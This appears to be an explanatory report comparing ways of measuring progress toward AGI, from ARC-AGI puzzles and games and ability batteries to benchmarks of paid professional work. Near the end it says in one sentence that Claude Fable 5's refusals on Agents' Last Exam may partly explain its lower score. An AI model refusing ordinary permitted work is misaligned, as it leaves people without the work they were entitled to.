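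Two techniques sharply raised scores on ARC-AGI-1 in 2024. The first, test-time training, trains a model further on each task's own examples before it answers. The second, used in reasoning models, is to work through a problem step by step before replying. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, made the breakthrough that December. Language models without such reasoning still did poorly on the benchmark in March 2026, so it had measured a real difference between two kinds of system.

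ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It kept the grids but combined several rules in each task, and people needed about five minutes per task instead of thirty seconds. At first, reasoning models could solve almost none of the tasks. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* quotes test results in which o3 scored up to 53% on the first version and no more than 3% on the second. By the end of the year, GPT-5.2 had reached 52.9% on ARC-AGI-2.

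| Date | Benchmark | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | ARC-AGI-1 | Contest winner | about 20% |
| 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | Contest entry with test-time training | 53.5% |
| April 2025 | ARC-AGI-1 | o3, medium effort | 53% |
| April 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | o3, medium effort | under 3% |
| 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | Contest winner, from NVIDIA | 24% |
| December 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | GPT-5.2 | 52.9% |
| March 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
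| September 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% |
| September 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

The contest entries aren't directly comparable with the commercial models, because contestants had to work with limited computing power. The survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) gives a slightly higher figure for 2024, 55.5% by the team MindsAI.

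A post titled *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* noted that GPT-5.2 cost $1.90 per task, while ARC Prize had paid people $5 per task solved, plus a show-up fee. It also raised the question of why only two to five out of nine people had found the intended solution. When ARC Prize says people can solve 100% of a benchmark, it means somebody solved each task, and a typical person may solve far fewer.

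ARC Prize believes that the scores on both versions rose partly because models trained on imitations of the test tasks. A developer can ask a model to invent tasks in the same style, have it solve them, keep the solutions that a program confirms, and train on the reasoning that led to them. After millions of repetitions, any "new" task is close to one the model has practised. As evidence, *ARC-AGI-3* quotes the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on an ARC-AGI-2 task. The prompt contained only numbers and did not mention ARC, but the model named the colour that ARC uses for each number.

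This shows that Gemini's training data included ARC material. That material could have come from the thousands of public web pages that discuss the tasks and their colours, so this doesn't show that Google built imitations of the tasks. It also doesn't show how many points the exposure added to Gemini's score.

### ARC-AGI-3

The third version, released in March 2026, replaced the grids with small video games. The player sees a square of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player gets no instructions and has to find out what the keys do, what the objects are and what counts as winning. Games have several levels, and later ones combine what the player learned in earlier ones. This brings ARC-AGI close to the setting that Legg and Hutter described, in which an agent has to learn how an environment works without being told.

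ARC Prize designed the games to resist the methods that had worked before:

- Against imitation, it made the 110 private games deliberately different from the 25 public ones, and harder. Half of the private games are for testing commercial models, and ARC Prize keeps the others for its contest.
- To check that games differed from one another, it asked whether one program could solve two of them while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions put together. If so, they were probably too similar.
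- Against luck, it required that random play solve a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts, with exceptions for the introductory levels.
- Against trial and error, it scored players on how few actions they used.

The last change addressed a problem with the 2025 preview. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports that the preview ranked entries by the number of levels completed and used the number of actions only to break ties. Programs could take up to 96,000 steps per game, and the best entry scored 12.58% by exploring as many moves as it could.

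### The squared score and the human baseline

For each completed level, ARC Prize divides the number of actions a person needed, h, by the number the system needed, a, and squares the result:

level score = (h/a)²

If the human figure is 10 actions, the scores are as follows.

| Actions by the system | h/a | Level score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 100% |
| 12 | 83% | 69% |
| 20 | 50% | 25% |
| 50 | 20% | 4% |
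| 100 | 10% | 1% |

ARC Prize uses the last row as an example, but no model can score that 1% on its official leaderboard. ARC Prize stops each run there at five times the human figure to save money, so the system that needs 100 actions would fail the level.

Later levels count for more. In a game with six levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the last a weight of 6, so someone who finishes only the first four can earn at most 10/21, or 48%. A system that beats the human figure gets a small bonus, which can make up for a slow level elsewhere but can't lift the game's score above 100%. (The *ARC-AGI-3* paper contradicts itself on the size of the bonus. Its text limits a level to 115%, while its formula squares 1.15 and so allows 132%.)

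Sources differ on which human player sets the standard for ARC-AGI-3 because ARC Prize changed the rule. At launch, the standard was the second-best of ten people playing the game for the first time, as The Decoder reported in *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. In April 2026, ARC Prize switched to the median player on each level, explaining in *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* that one unusually efficient run should no longer set the standard. ARC Prize's documentation still gave the median rule in August, and *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, a paper from November 2026, also uses it.

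ARC Prize takes this "median" only over the people who completed the level, and with an even number it uses the slower of the middle two. If two people out of ten finish, the slower one sets the baseline. ARC Prize also kept only games that at least two of the ten could finish.

momom2, in *momom2's Shortform*, an online commentary, calls this "basically p-hacking" and says that the squared score is close to a binary measure of whether a machine matches the best human. The second complaint is exaggerated, since a system that uses 20% more actions than the baseline still gets 69%. The first has some force. "Humans score 100%" follows from how ARC Prize chose the games and the baseline, so it isn't a finding about ordinary people. A fairer figure would be the average score of all ten players, with zeros for the levels they never reached.

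The score also counts only moves, so a machine can compute for any length of time between them without lowering its score. GPT-6 Astra's best run cost about $340 per game, while ARC Prize's human testers received around $20 per solved game, including their fee for attending. In 2019, Chollet had mentioned computing, time and energy as other kinds of efficiency that a measure could include. ARC-AGI-3 leaves them out of the score but shows the cost beside it.

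### Astra and the two harnesses

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, no frontier model scored above 0.5%. Less than six months later, on 3 September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two sets of results for the model on the same private games.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard harness | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
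|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |

A commercial model normally receives each move as a separate request, and what carries over between requests depends on the harness, the software between the model and the game. With the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote for itself. The Provider Adapter also kept Astra's hidden reasoning between requests, in a form that outsiders can't read, and condensed the conversation when it grew too long. Neither harness included instructions on how to play.

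There are three good arguments for treating the Standard result as the real one. First, the Standard test treats every company's model alike, whereas adapters differ between companies. Second, deciding what to write down is arguably part of the ability being tested. Third, outsiders can't inspect what the adapter carries forward. In *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, Constantin (2026) adds that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even with its reasoning effort set to none, and concludes that the software mattered more than the reasoning.

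But people don't forget their own thoughts between moves, and ARC Prize never asked its human testers to play from written notes alone. An adapter of this kind contains no knowledge of the games, unlike the harnesses ARC Prize had warned about in March, which researchers had built for three of the public games. One such harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and left it at 0% on another. ARC Prize had also predicted that the best general ideas from harnesses would end up inside the companies' products. Once that happens, the boundary between a model and its memory depends on how the company packages them.

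The adapter supplied memory but not strategy, so the gap of about 37 points between the two results suggests that most of Astra's failures on the Standard harness came from losing track, rather than from being unable to work out the games. The 62.7% score is better for comparing models, while the 99.9% score is better evidence of what a customer's system can learn. A milestone could reasonably count memory software as part of the system if users get the same software, unchanged, for other long tasks, and exclude anything its designers tuned on the games.

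A related dispute is about what the games test. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues that performance depends on perception, not planning, because models receive the picture as a table of numbers. ARC Prize had rejected that explanation in March, pointing to the model that went from 0% to 97.1% on the same input with a harness from Duke University. But that harness let the model write programs to search and transform what it had seen, which may have been the help with perception that it needed.

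### Why ARC Prize doesn't call it AGI

ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It called Astra's result a major milestone and reported that the model used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, but it said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI. The games have a narrow format, fixed rules and definite goals, so they don't represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world.

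ARC Prize did not change its standard here, because it had said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. Its earlier slogan is consistent with that. The Decoder's *New ARC-AGI-3 benchmark shows that humans still outperform LLMs* reported that in July 2025 ARC Prize wrote of the gap between people and machines, "As long as that gap remains, we do not have AGI." The slogan makes closing the gap necessary for AGI, but doesn't say that closing it would be enough.

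The same logic limits the whole series, because ARC Prize looks for tasks that are "easy for humans, hard for AI" and looks for new ones once machines master them. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes the related objection that ARC may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle. ARC Prize is considering how its next benchmark could test open-ended innovation and AI systems that improve themselves, both of which are further from the original idea of a puzzle that an untrained person can solve in minutes.

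### Whether new tasks stay new

ARC-AGI-3's score counts every action a system takes in a game, but not what the system learned beforehand. In Chollet's terms, it accounts for experience but not priors. This would be harmless if every player started with the same core knowledge, and ARC Prize designed the games so that no other knowledge should help. But a company that wanted a high score could hire designers to produce thousands of grid games with hidden rules, then train its model on them. If the model then scored 99.9%, the reason could be that it learns new games quickly or that few of the games are really new to it.

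ARC Prize calls this "domain-specific overfitting" and says it will discount it as far as possible in its official results. It can refuse to use a specialised harness, but it can't see what a commercial model was trained on. The specialised harnesses failed to transfer, which shows that the differences between the public and private games give some protection. But tuning a harness on three games is much weaker preparation than training a model on thousands.

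Many of the human testers in San Francisco had presumably played video games before too, and nobody would call that cheating. A model that can learn any small game a person invents, after practising on many others, has a real and fairly broad ability. Its result is still valid if it trained on similar games, but it is evidence of an ability to learn games of this type rather than to learn in general, and it gives little indication of whether the model could learn an unfamiliar trade.

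The clearest results from each version of ARC-AGI have therefore come at its release, from models that developers had finished before they could train on anything like it. On ARC-AGI-3 those models all scored 0.5% or less, but they also played without the memory that later helped Astra so much. Running them again with an adapter like Astra's would show how much of the rise came from better memory. Any remaining gap would be due to newer training, which could have improved the models' ability to learn or their preparation for this kind of task. To separate these effects, testers would need a kind of task that developers had not anticipated, and it would serve this purpose only until developers had time to train models on it.

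## Generality as breadth: levels, ability batteries and overall scores

A system might learn new grid games quickly and still be unable to follow a film or remember yesterday's conversation. Researchers who see generality as breadth want evidence of many different abilities. They have to decide which abilities to include, how good a system must be at each, and what to conclude when it does well on most and badly on the rest.

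### Google DeepMind's levels

"Levels of AGI", a Google DeepMind paper by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), classifies AI systems by performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people. A narrow system does one task or a clearly defined set, while a general one does a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples in 2023 |
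|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | – | Calculator software | Websites that pass tasks to human workers |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | SHRDLU, Terry Winograd's 1971 program | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
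| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None |

From level 2 upwards, a system is compared with adults who have the relevant skill, so its written English is judged against that of fluent, literate people. A general system's level is the one it reaches on most tasks. Morris and colleagues thought that the language models of 2023 were Competent at short essays and simple programming but only Emerging at most other tasks, such as mathematics and getting facts right, so they classed the models as "Emerging AGI". In their view, Competent AGI came closest to what most earlier definitions had meant by AGI.

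The scheme follows six principles that Morris and colleagues drew from nine earlier definitions. Two of them explain the table: a definition should cover both performance and generality, and it should mark stages instead of a single endpoint. The other four concern testing. Testers should look at what a system can do, not how it does it, so AGI need not be conscious. The tasks should be mental, not physical, and should include learning a new skill and knowing when to ask for help. They should also resemble things that people value in real life. A successful demonstration should be enough, even if nobody deploys the system.

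Morris and colleagues describe the placements in the table as approximate and say that firm ones would need a standard benchmark, which they chose not to propose. For example, they rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures are better than most people can draw, but their definition of Expert requires a system to match the top tenth of people who have the skill.

### A level below human competence

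Emerging AGI is the natural candidate for a proto-general criterion because it is the only level of general AI below Competent. It can't serve as one as written, because systems had already reached it when the paper appeared and "somewhat better than an unskilled human" doesn't correspond to any score. Making it checkable would require listing the tasks, measuring how well a stated group of unskilled people do them, and deciding which tools the people and the AI systems may use.

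A checkable criterion would also have to state how many tasks a system must pass. Morris and colleagues write that passing "the majority" of a benchmark is enough for practical purposes, then that the right share is probably very high but below 100%, but they don't settle on a number. On a list of 100 tasks, the pass mark could be anywhere from 51 to 99. They also leave open whether some tasks, such as learning a new skill, should be compulsory.

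Another option is to keep the Competent standard, which uses a percentile that testers can measure, but require it on a smaller share of tasks. It would still be a demanding standard, because the comparison group changes with every task. A system's Finnish translations are compared with those of people who know Finnish, and its tax returns with those of people who can prepare them. Hardly anyone reaches the median of the skilled group on most of a long and varied list of tasks, so a Competent AGI would have a much wider range than any single person.

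### The ten abilities of *A Definition of AGI*

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines an AGI as an AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. This reference person is the same for every task. The paper's 33 contributors include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, Gary Marcus and the psychologist Kevin McGrew.

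They took their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed through more than a century of factor analysis. This method looks for a smaller number of abilities that could explain the correlations between people's scores on many tests. If people who are good at recalling word lists also tend to be good at recalling stories, but are no better than others at rotating shapes in their heads, factor analysis would suggest one ability behind both memory tests and another behind the rotation test. The theory puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing below it, and narrow ones such as scanning a maze at the bottom. Most major clinical intelligence tests now follow it to some extent.

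The definition uses ten broad abilities, each worth 10% of an "AGI Score", and a system is an AGI if it scores 100%. The table gives the scores of OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (August 2025).

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Predict what happens to a dropped bottle | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a text | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4% | 10% |
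| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that meets several conditions | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Add a number to a short list and reverse it | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall the plot of last weekend's film | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Repeat a rhythm | 0% | 6% |
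| Speed | Copy out a passage quickly | 3% | 3% |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

GPT-5 gained 30 points over GPT-4, including 7 from reasoning and 6 from mathematics. Another 10, a third of the apparent progress towards AGI, came from vision and hearing, which GPT-4 lacked entirely in this assessment. In August 2026, the project's web page, also titled *A Definition of AGI*, still gave scores only for these two models, both of which are now old.

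GPT-5's profile is very uneven. It scored full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero for storing new memories. It could not recall an address the user had mentioned earlier that day or apply a formatting rule discussed that week. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a form of amnesia and consider it perhaps the most significant obstacle to AGI.

Developers work around the problem by giving a model very long inputs, such as all the code in a project, so that it has less to remember. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions", because a strength in one area hides a weakness in another. They argue that long inputs are expensive and will not scale to work that builds up over days or weeks. That may be right, but a program could pass some of their own tests by using a workaround. For example, if it saved notes between conversations, it could recall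 a shopping list, and a grader who saw only the answer would have to give it credit.

An uneven profile also makes loose claims about AGI easy to defend. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* examines the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Neither DeepMind's levels nor *A Definition of AGI* supported this claim on evidence from 2024 and 2025. The levels require "most" tasks, which can be far more than "many", and the AGI Score reaches 100% only if a system can do all of them.

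### Adding up the abilities

Imagine a system that scores 100% on nine abilities and 0% on the tenth. If x₁ to x₁₀ are its scores, there are three simple ways to combine them:

arithmetic mean = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x₁₀)/10

geometric mean = (x₁ × x₂ × … × x₁₀)^(1/10)

minimum = the lowest of x₁ to x₁₀

The arithmetic mean is 900/10, or 90%. The geometric mean is 0 because one score is 0, and the minimum is also 0. The table applies the same rules to other profiles, with GPT-5's scores rescaled so that full marks on an ability count as 100%.

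| Profile | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine abilities at 100%, one at 0% | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Nine at 100%, one at 1% | 90% | 63% | 1% |
| Nine at 100%, one at 50% | 95% | 93% | 50% |
| All ten at 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| GPT-5 | 57% | 0% | 0% |

Under the arithmetic mean, which the AGI Score uses, a point gained on any ability makes up for a point lost on any other, so a system with total amnesia can get the same score as one that is slightly weak at everything. Under the geometric mean, doubling one ability's score makes up for halving another's, but a zero on any ability makes the overall score zero. Under the minimum, the overall score is the lowest ability score, so strengths never offset weaknesses.

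Both of the stricter rules give GPT-4 and GPT-5 a score of zero, so they show no progress between 2023 and 2025. The geometric mean is also extremely sensitive to scores near zero. If a grader had given GPT-5 1% for memory storage instead of 0%, its geometric mean would have risen from 0% to 39%.

Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine whose power depends on its weakest parts, but they rate a system by the sum of its ability scores. The analogy suits the lowest score better. They acknowledge that a total can mislead, since a system could score 90% with no long-term memory, and they recommend publishing the full profile of scores alongside it.

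All three rules give 100% only when every ability is at 100%, so the choice between them doesn't affect the definition's threshold for AGI. It does affect any lower threshold, including a proto-general one. An arithmetic mean of 90% allows one ability to be completely missing. A mean of 95% guarantees that no ability is below 50%, but a system could still reach it with only 50% for memory storage. Adam Khoja, one of the 33 contributors, has forecast a 50% chance that a system will score at least 95% by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In a later note on *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), he wrote that newer models had made him more confident.

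Whether a system's strengths make up for its weaknesses depends on the work. A system that can't hear may still draft contracts well, but one that remembers nothing from day to day will struggle to run a long project, even if it is very good at mathematics.

### Weights, clusters and graders

Hendrycks and colleagues admit that the equal weights are a choice, and other weights would be reasonable. Doubling the weight of knowledge, literacy and mathematics would raise GPT-5's score from 57% to 66%, while doubling the weight of the three kinds of memory instead would lower it to 50%. No set of weights could put GPT-4 ahead of GPT-5, because GPT-5 did at least as well on every ability. Weights matter most when a fixed pass mark decides the result, or when each of two systems is better on some abilities.

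A deeper objection is that the listed abilities come from the way scores cluster in people, and machines may not share that pattern. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) describes "working memory" and "processing speed" as not very informative about AI. GPT-5's 3% for speed supports this view. The model read, wrote and calculated quickly but lost the other points on tasks such as moving a mouse or reacting to a sound, so the score mostly reflects how it handled images, sound and a pointer.

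Running a factor analysis on AI models instead doesn't solve the problem. Zhou and colleagues point out that two such studies a few months apart found different factors because the available models had changed. Human populations are stable enough that this doesn't happen.

The objection doesn't refute the definition, because the definition doesn't depend on the abilities clustering in machines. We can ask whether a machine can do everything on a list of things that educated adults can do, even if those abilities don't cluster. Clustering matters when a few tasks stand in for a broad ability, which is again a question of construct validity.

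Scores also depend on the grader. Some tasks have a definite answer, but others require the grader to judge whether a paragraph is well organised or a synthetic voice sounds natural. Hendrycks and colleagues expect different people to produce their own scores, and leave readers to decide whether a particular grader was reasonable. Two honest graders could therefore disagree about whether the same system reaches a pass mark.

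Hendrycks and colleagues defend this openness by arguing that their definition specifies tasks, not datasets. Graders can use the best tests available at the time, reword questions to catch memorised answers, and replace a dataset when it saturates. Passing a particular dataset is usually necessary but not enough. This flexibility is a good reason to expect the definition to outlast any one benchmark, but it makes scores from different years harder to compare.

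The term "well-educated adult" is also inexact. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that a score of 100% represents someone who has mastered all the tested abilities, not a typical graduate. Many graduates would fail the calculus or rhythm tasks.

### Profiles against a human sample

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* that earlier attempts, including *A Definition of AGI*, don't cover the full range of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people. The team includes Meredith Ringel Morris and Shane Legg, who also worked on the levels. Their Google DeepMind framework has ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, each combine several of these.

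Burnell and colleagues propose to test systems in three steps:

1. The system attempts many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private and differ in format and difficulty, and an independent third party should check both the tasks and the results.
2. A large sample of adults does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. The sample should represent the population of adults who have at least finished secondary school.
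3. For each faculty, testers calculate what percentage of the people the system outperforms, and how uncertain that figure is.

The result is a profile with no overall score, so strengths in one faculty can't hide a gap in another. Burnell and colleagues suggest that a system above the median on all ten faculties would probably do well in many real situations. They write that it would match the cognitive capabilities of at least half the sample, but this is true only of each faculty separately. If people's scores followed a normal distribution and every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, only one person in eleven would be below the median on all ten. A system just above the median on every faculty would outperform those people on all ten, but nearly everyone else would beat it on at least one.

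A person above the median on all ten would be equally rare. Requiring median performance on every ability is therefore stricter than requiring a system to be as capable as an average person, and a proto-general criterion based on these profiles could reasonably set a lower percentile.

Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because that is what users get and developers often don't disclose how the parts work. They acknowledge that this can defeat the purpose of a test. For example, if a system can look up historical events online, a test of its memory may measure its ability to search instead. They say the people in the sample should at least have the same tools as the system.

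So far, the framework is a plan, and the paper's profiles describe hypothetical systems. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the available tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Google's *Measuring progress toward AGI* announced a hackathon with the data-science platform Kaggle to help build the missing tests.

### Rating the demands of each task

Zhou, José Hernández-Orallo and their colleagues use their ADeLe method, introduced in an earlier section, to measure abilities against the demands of tasks instead of against other people or models. Microsoft's *ADeLe* describes the version of the study that *Nature* published in 2026.

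The researchers wrote 18 rubrics, with 11 for cognitive abilities, five for areas of knowledge, and two for how unusual and how long a task is. Each rubric rates how much a question demands, from 0 for no demand to 5 or more. For example, a question about where Sally will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away may need level 4 in understanding other minds but level 0 in handling quantities. The researchers used GPT-4o to apply the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and its ratings agreed closely with the consensus ratings of five people.

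To measure a model's knowledge of natural science, the researchers select questions that demand at least as much of that knowledge as of any other ability. They fit a curve to the model's success rate at each level of that demand. The model's ability is the level at which it would succeed half the time. Llama 3.1 405B had an ability of 4.3 and answered 62% of the selected questions correctly. Repeating the hardest questions hundreds of times would cut that percentage to below 40% but leave the ability at 4.3.

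This can avoid the problem of aggregation. Suppose a model's levels on four abilities are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because its second ability is too low, and the surplus on the third doesn't help. On a task that demands 1, 1, 4 and 0, the same weakness would matter little. The model's average level is 2.25 whichever task it faces, so the average can't be used to predict this difference.

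The simple comparison is only an illustration. To make predictions, the researchers trained a statistical model on each system's results, using the demand ratings as inputs. Across 15 language models, this method predicted success on individual questions better than their other methods, especially on unfamiliar tasks and benchmarks.

The first set of questions covers only text, and most of its benchmarks require no spatial reasoning or understanding of other minds. The scales also have no level that counts as general. Someone could use them as a criterion by setting a minimum for each ability, or by choosing a varied set of real tasks and requiring a system's profile to meet the demands of a stated share of them.

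## Generality as doing human work

Another group of criteria counts a machine as general if it can do the jobs people do. Any list of abilities leaves room to argue about what belongs on it, but employers have already divided work into jobs, and they judge and pay for the results.

### Jobs, coffee and degrees

In 2005 Nils Nilsson, a founder of AI research, proposed replacing the Turing test with an employment test. Programs would pass if they could do the jobs people ordinarily do, and the fraction of jobs they could do acceptably would measure progress. His lecture slides include computer programmer, receptionist, and maid and housekeeping cleaner as examples, so he meant physical work to count. *What is AGI?* (2013), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), points out that he then relaxed the test. Machines would only need to be capable of automating the jobs, partly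 because many jobs would disappear, as making buggy whips had.

Nilsson's proposal doesn't specify who decides what is acceptable, or whether a job with three million workers counts for more than one with three hundred. He also wrote of "programs" in the plural, so a separate program for each job could pass without any of them being general. MIRI suggested a fixed list of jobs with a vocational exam for each, such as the written and driving tests for a commercial driver's licence. That would make the test checkable, but the exams would be proxy tasks, because they assume a human candidate who has abilities they don't test, such as noticing a strange smell from the brakes.

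In 2007, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak predicted that no robot would ever make coffee in a house it had never seen before. Ben Goertzel and colleagues turned this prediction into the coffee test in 2012. The robot passes if it enters an average American house, finds the coffee and the machine, and works out which buttons to press. They did not say how many houses it must try, how long it may take or how much it may break. Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* calls the coffee test a special case of Nilsson's test. It is a narrow case because a company could train a robot on thousands of kitchens and nothing else.

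The robot student test requires earning a degree, which is preparation for work rather than work itself. In 2013 MIRI thought it was probably harder than the coffee test and easier than the employment test. Language models have made it doubtful that the student test is harder than the coffee test, because they can write essays but can't physically make coffee.

OpenAI's criterion is stricter than Nilsson's in one way, because it requires outperforming humans at "most economically valuable work", not just doing jobs acceptably. But "most" could refer to occupations, hours or wages, and "humans" could mean typical workers or the best ones.

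### Three benchmarks of paid work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is an attempt to measure economically valuable work directly. It covers 44 occupations with high total wages and mostly digital tasks, drawn from the nine sectors that each contribute over 5% of US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, such as preparing a price quote for a customer. For 220 of the tasks, experts in the same occupation compared unlabeled work by a model and a professional. The comparison wasn't perfectly blind, because Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

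Claude Opus 4.1 did best at launch, matching or beating the professional's work in 47.6% of comparisons. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74%, according to the Epoch AI report *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026). These scores count ties in the model's favour, so if two equally good workers tied in 14% of comparisons, each would win 43% and score 57%. GPT-5.2 Pro won 60% and tied 14%, which is well above that level. In Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025), Tejal Patwardhan of OpenAI described measuring real-world performance as a key way to track progress towards AGI.

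AI systems do much worse on freelance work. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 finished projects, mostly from freelancers on the website Upwork, along with the original instructions and files. One project asks for a 3D model of a pair of earbuds and five animations of their features. Three evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version. The best system at launch, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Those projects made up 1.2% of the total value, so a claim about "most" work depends on whether one counts projects or dollars.

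In July 2026, Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The newsletter Import AI (2026) had given the figure as 16.1% earlier that month. Part of the increase may come from a better harness. The first systems had an hour per project, and newer ones had up to 24 hours and a second AI agent to criticise their work. But Brand and Burnham report that Claude Opus 4.5 scored only 4% with more time and better software, so those two changes alone don't explain the rise.

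The evaluators at launch agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence that they agree on which projects to accept. Two evaluators who each accepted one project in forty at random would agree 95% of the time, because they would both reject nearly everything. Agreement on acceptances will matter more as success rates rise.

Sun, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Exam*, tried to do without human graders. Their benchmark has 1,490 tasks in 55 fields of digital work, drawn from an official US classification of occupations. Only about a tenth of the tasks are public. An AI agent works on a virtual computer with professional software, and a script checks the result, often against a reference file that the agent can't see. Failing some checks means scoring zero however accurate the rest of the work is, as when a plan for cutting a metal part would make the cutting tool collide with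 something.

This makes grading cheaper and more consistent, but it limits the kinds of work the benchmark can include. Sun and colleagues would reject "design a role-playing game" as a task and accept "reproduce this existing game", because a script can compare a copy with the original. But designers often produce things that have no original to compare against.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | Agents' Last Exam |
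|---|---|---|---|
| Typical output | Documents and spreadsheets | Designs, 3D models, audio and video | Many kinds of professional files |
| Human time | 7 hours on average | 29 hours on average | Often days or weeks |
| Grader | Experts in the occupation | Trained evaluators | Mostly scripts |
| Success | At least as good as a professional's work | At least as good as the freelancer's, and acceptable to a client | Full marks |
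| Best score at launch | 47.6% (2025) | 2.5% (2025) | 24.0% (June 2026) |
| Later score | 74% (February 2026) | 15.8% (July 2026) | 59.3% (September 2026), scoring rule unclear |

### Why the scores differ

In February 2026 the best score was 74% on GDPval and 4% on the Remote Labor Index, although both compare AI with professionals and count equally good work as a success. The Center for AI Safety found that success rates on the index did not fall as projects took humans longer, unlike on the software tasks that METR uses for its time horizons, so the index's longer projects probably don't explain the gap. Models could take minutes to finish digital art or coding that would take a person hours, but they failed at some jobs that are quick for people, such as transcribing music.

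The type of work matters more. GDPval is mostly research and writing, which suits language models, while the index is mostly work with visual or audio output. Mazeika and colleagues also left out projects that evaluators couldn't easily inspect in a web browser, including back-end programming, so the index omits some of the work that models do best. GDPval's exclusions probably raise its scores. Patwardhan and colleagues excluded tasks that need much unwritten knowledge, proprietary software or communication with other people. They also put all the necessary context in the instructions, whereas in a real job, finding out what the client wants can be a large part of the work.

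Scores on Agents' Last Exam depend heavily on whether partial credit counts. GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's Codex harness got full marks on 24.0% of the tasks, but its average score, weighted by the size of the three difficulty levels, was about 42%. OpenAI later reported 59.3% for GPT-6 Astra, a figure the AGI Society repeats without saying which measure it is. *AgentTime* (2026) says the benchmark's own score gives partial credit. If OpenAI used that score, the improvement is from about 42% to 59%, rather than from 24%. No system that Sun and colleagues tested got full marks on more than one in 38 of the hardest tasks.

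The ranking of models also varies between benchmarks. Claude Fable 5 scored two and a half times as high as GPT-5.5 on the Remote Labor Index, but slightly lower on Agents' Last Exam, 22.0% to 24.0%. Its refusals on Agents' Last Exam may partly explain the difference. Any single figure for how much human work AI can do depends on the mix of jobs chosen, and that choice can change the models' ranking as well as their scores.

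### A job nobody has prepared for

In Ng's proposed Turing-AGI Test, a judge invents a remote job lasting several days, and the machine gets training and feedback as a new employee would. A skilled person can take the same test. Because developers don't know the job in advance, memorised answers and tuning to a published test set don't help. The test can also include things that GDPval and the Remote Labor Index leave out, such as talking to customers and improving after criticism. Developers could still train a model on thousands of simulated remote jobs, much as they could on thousands of grid games, but that would be broader preparation.

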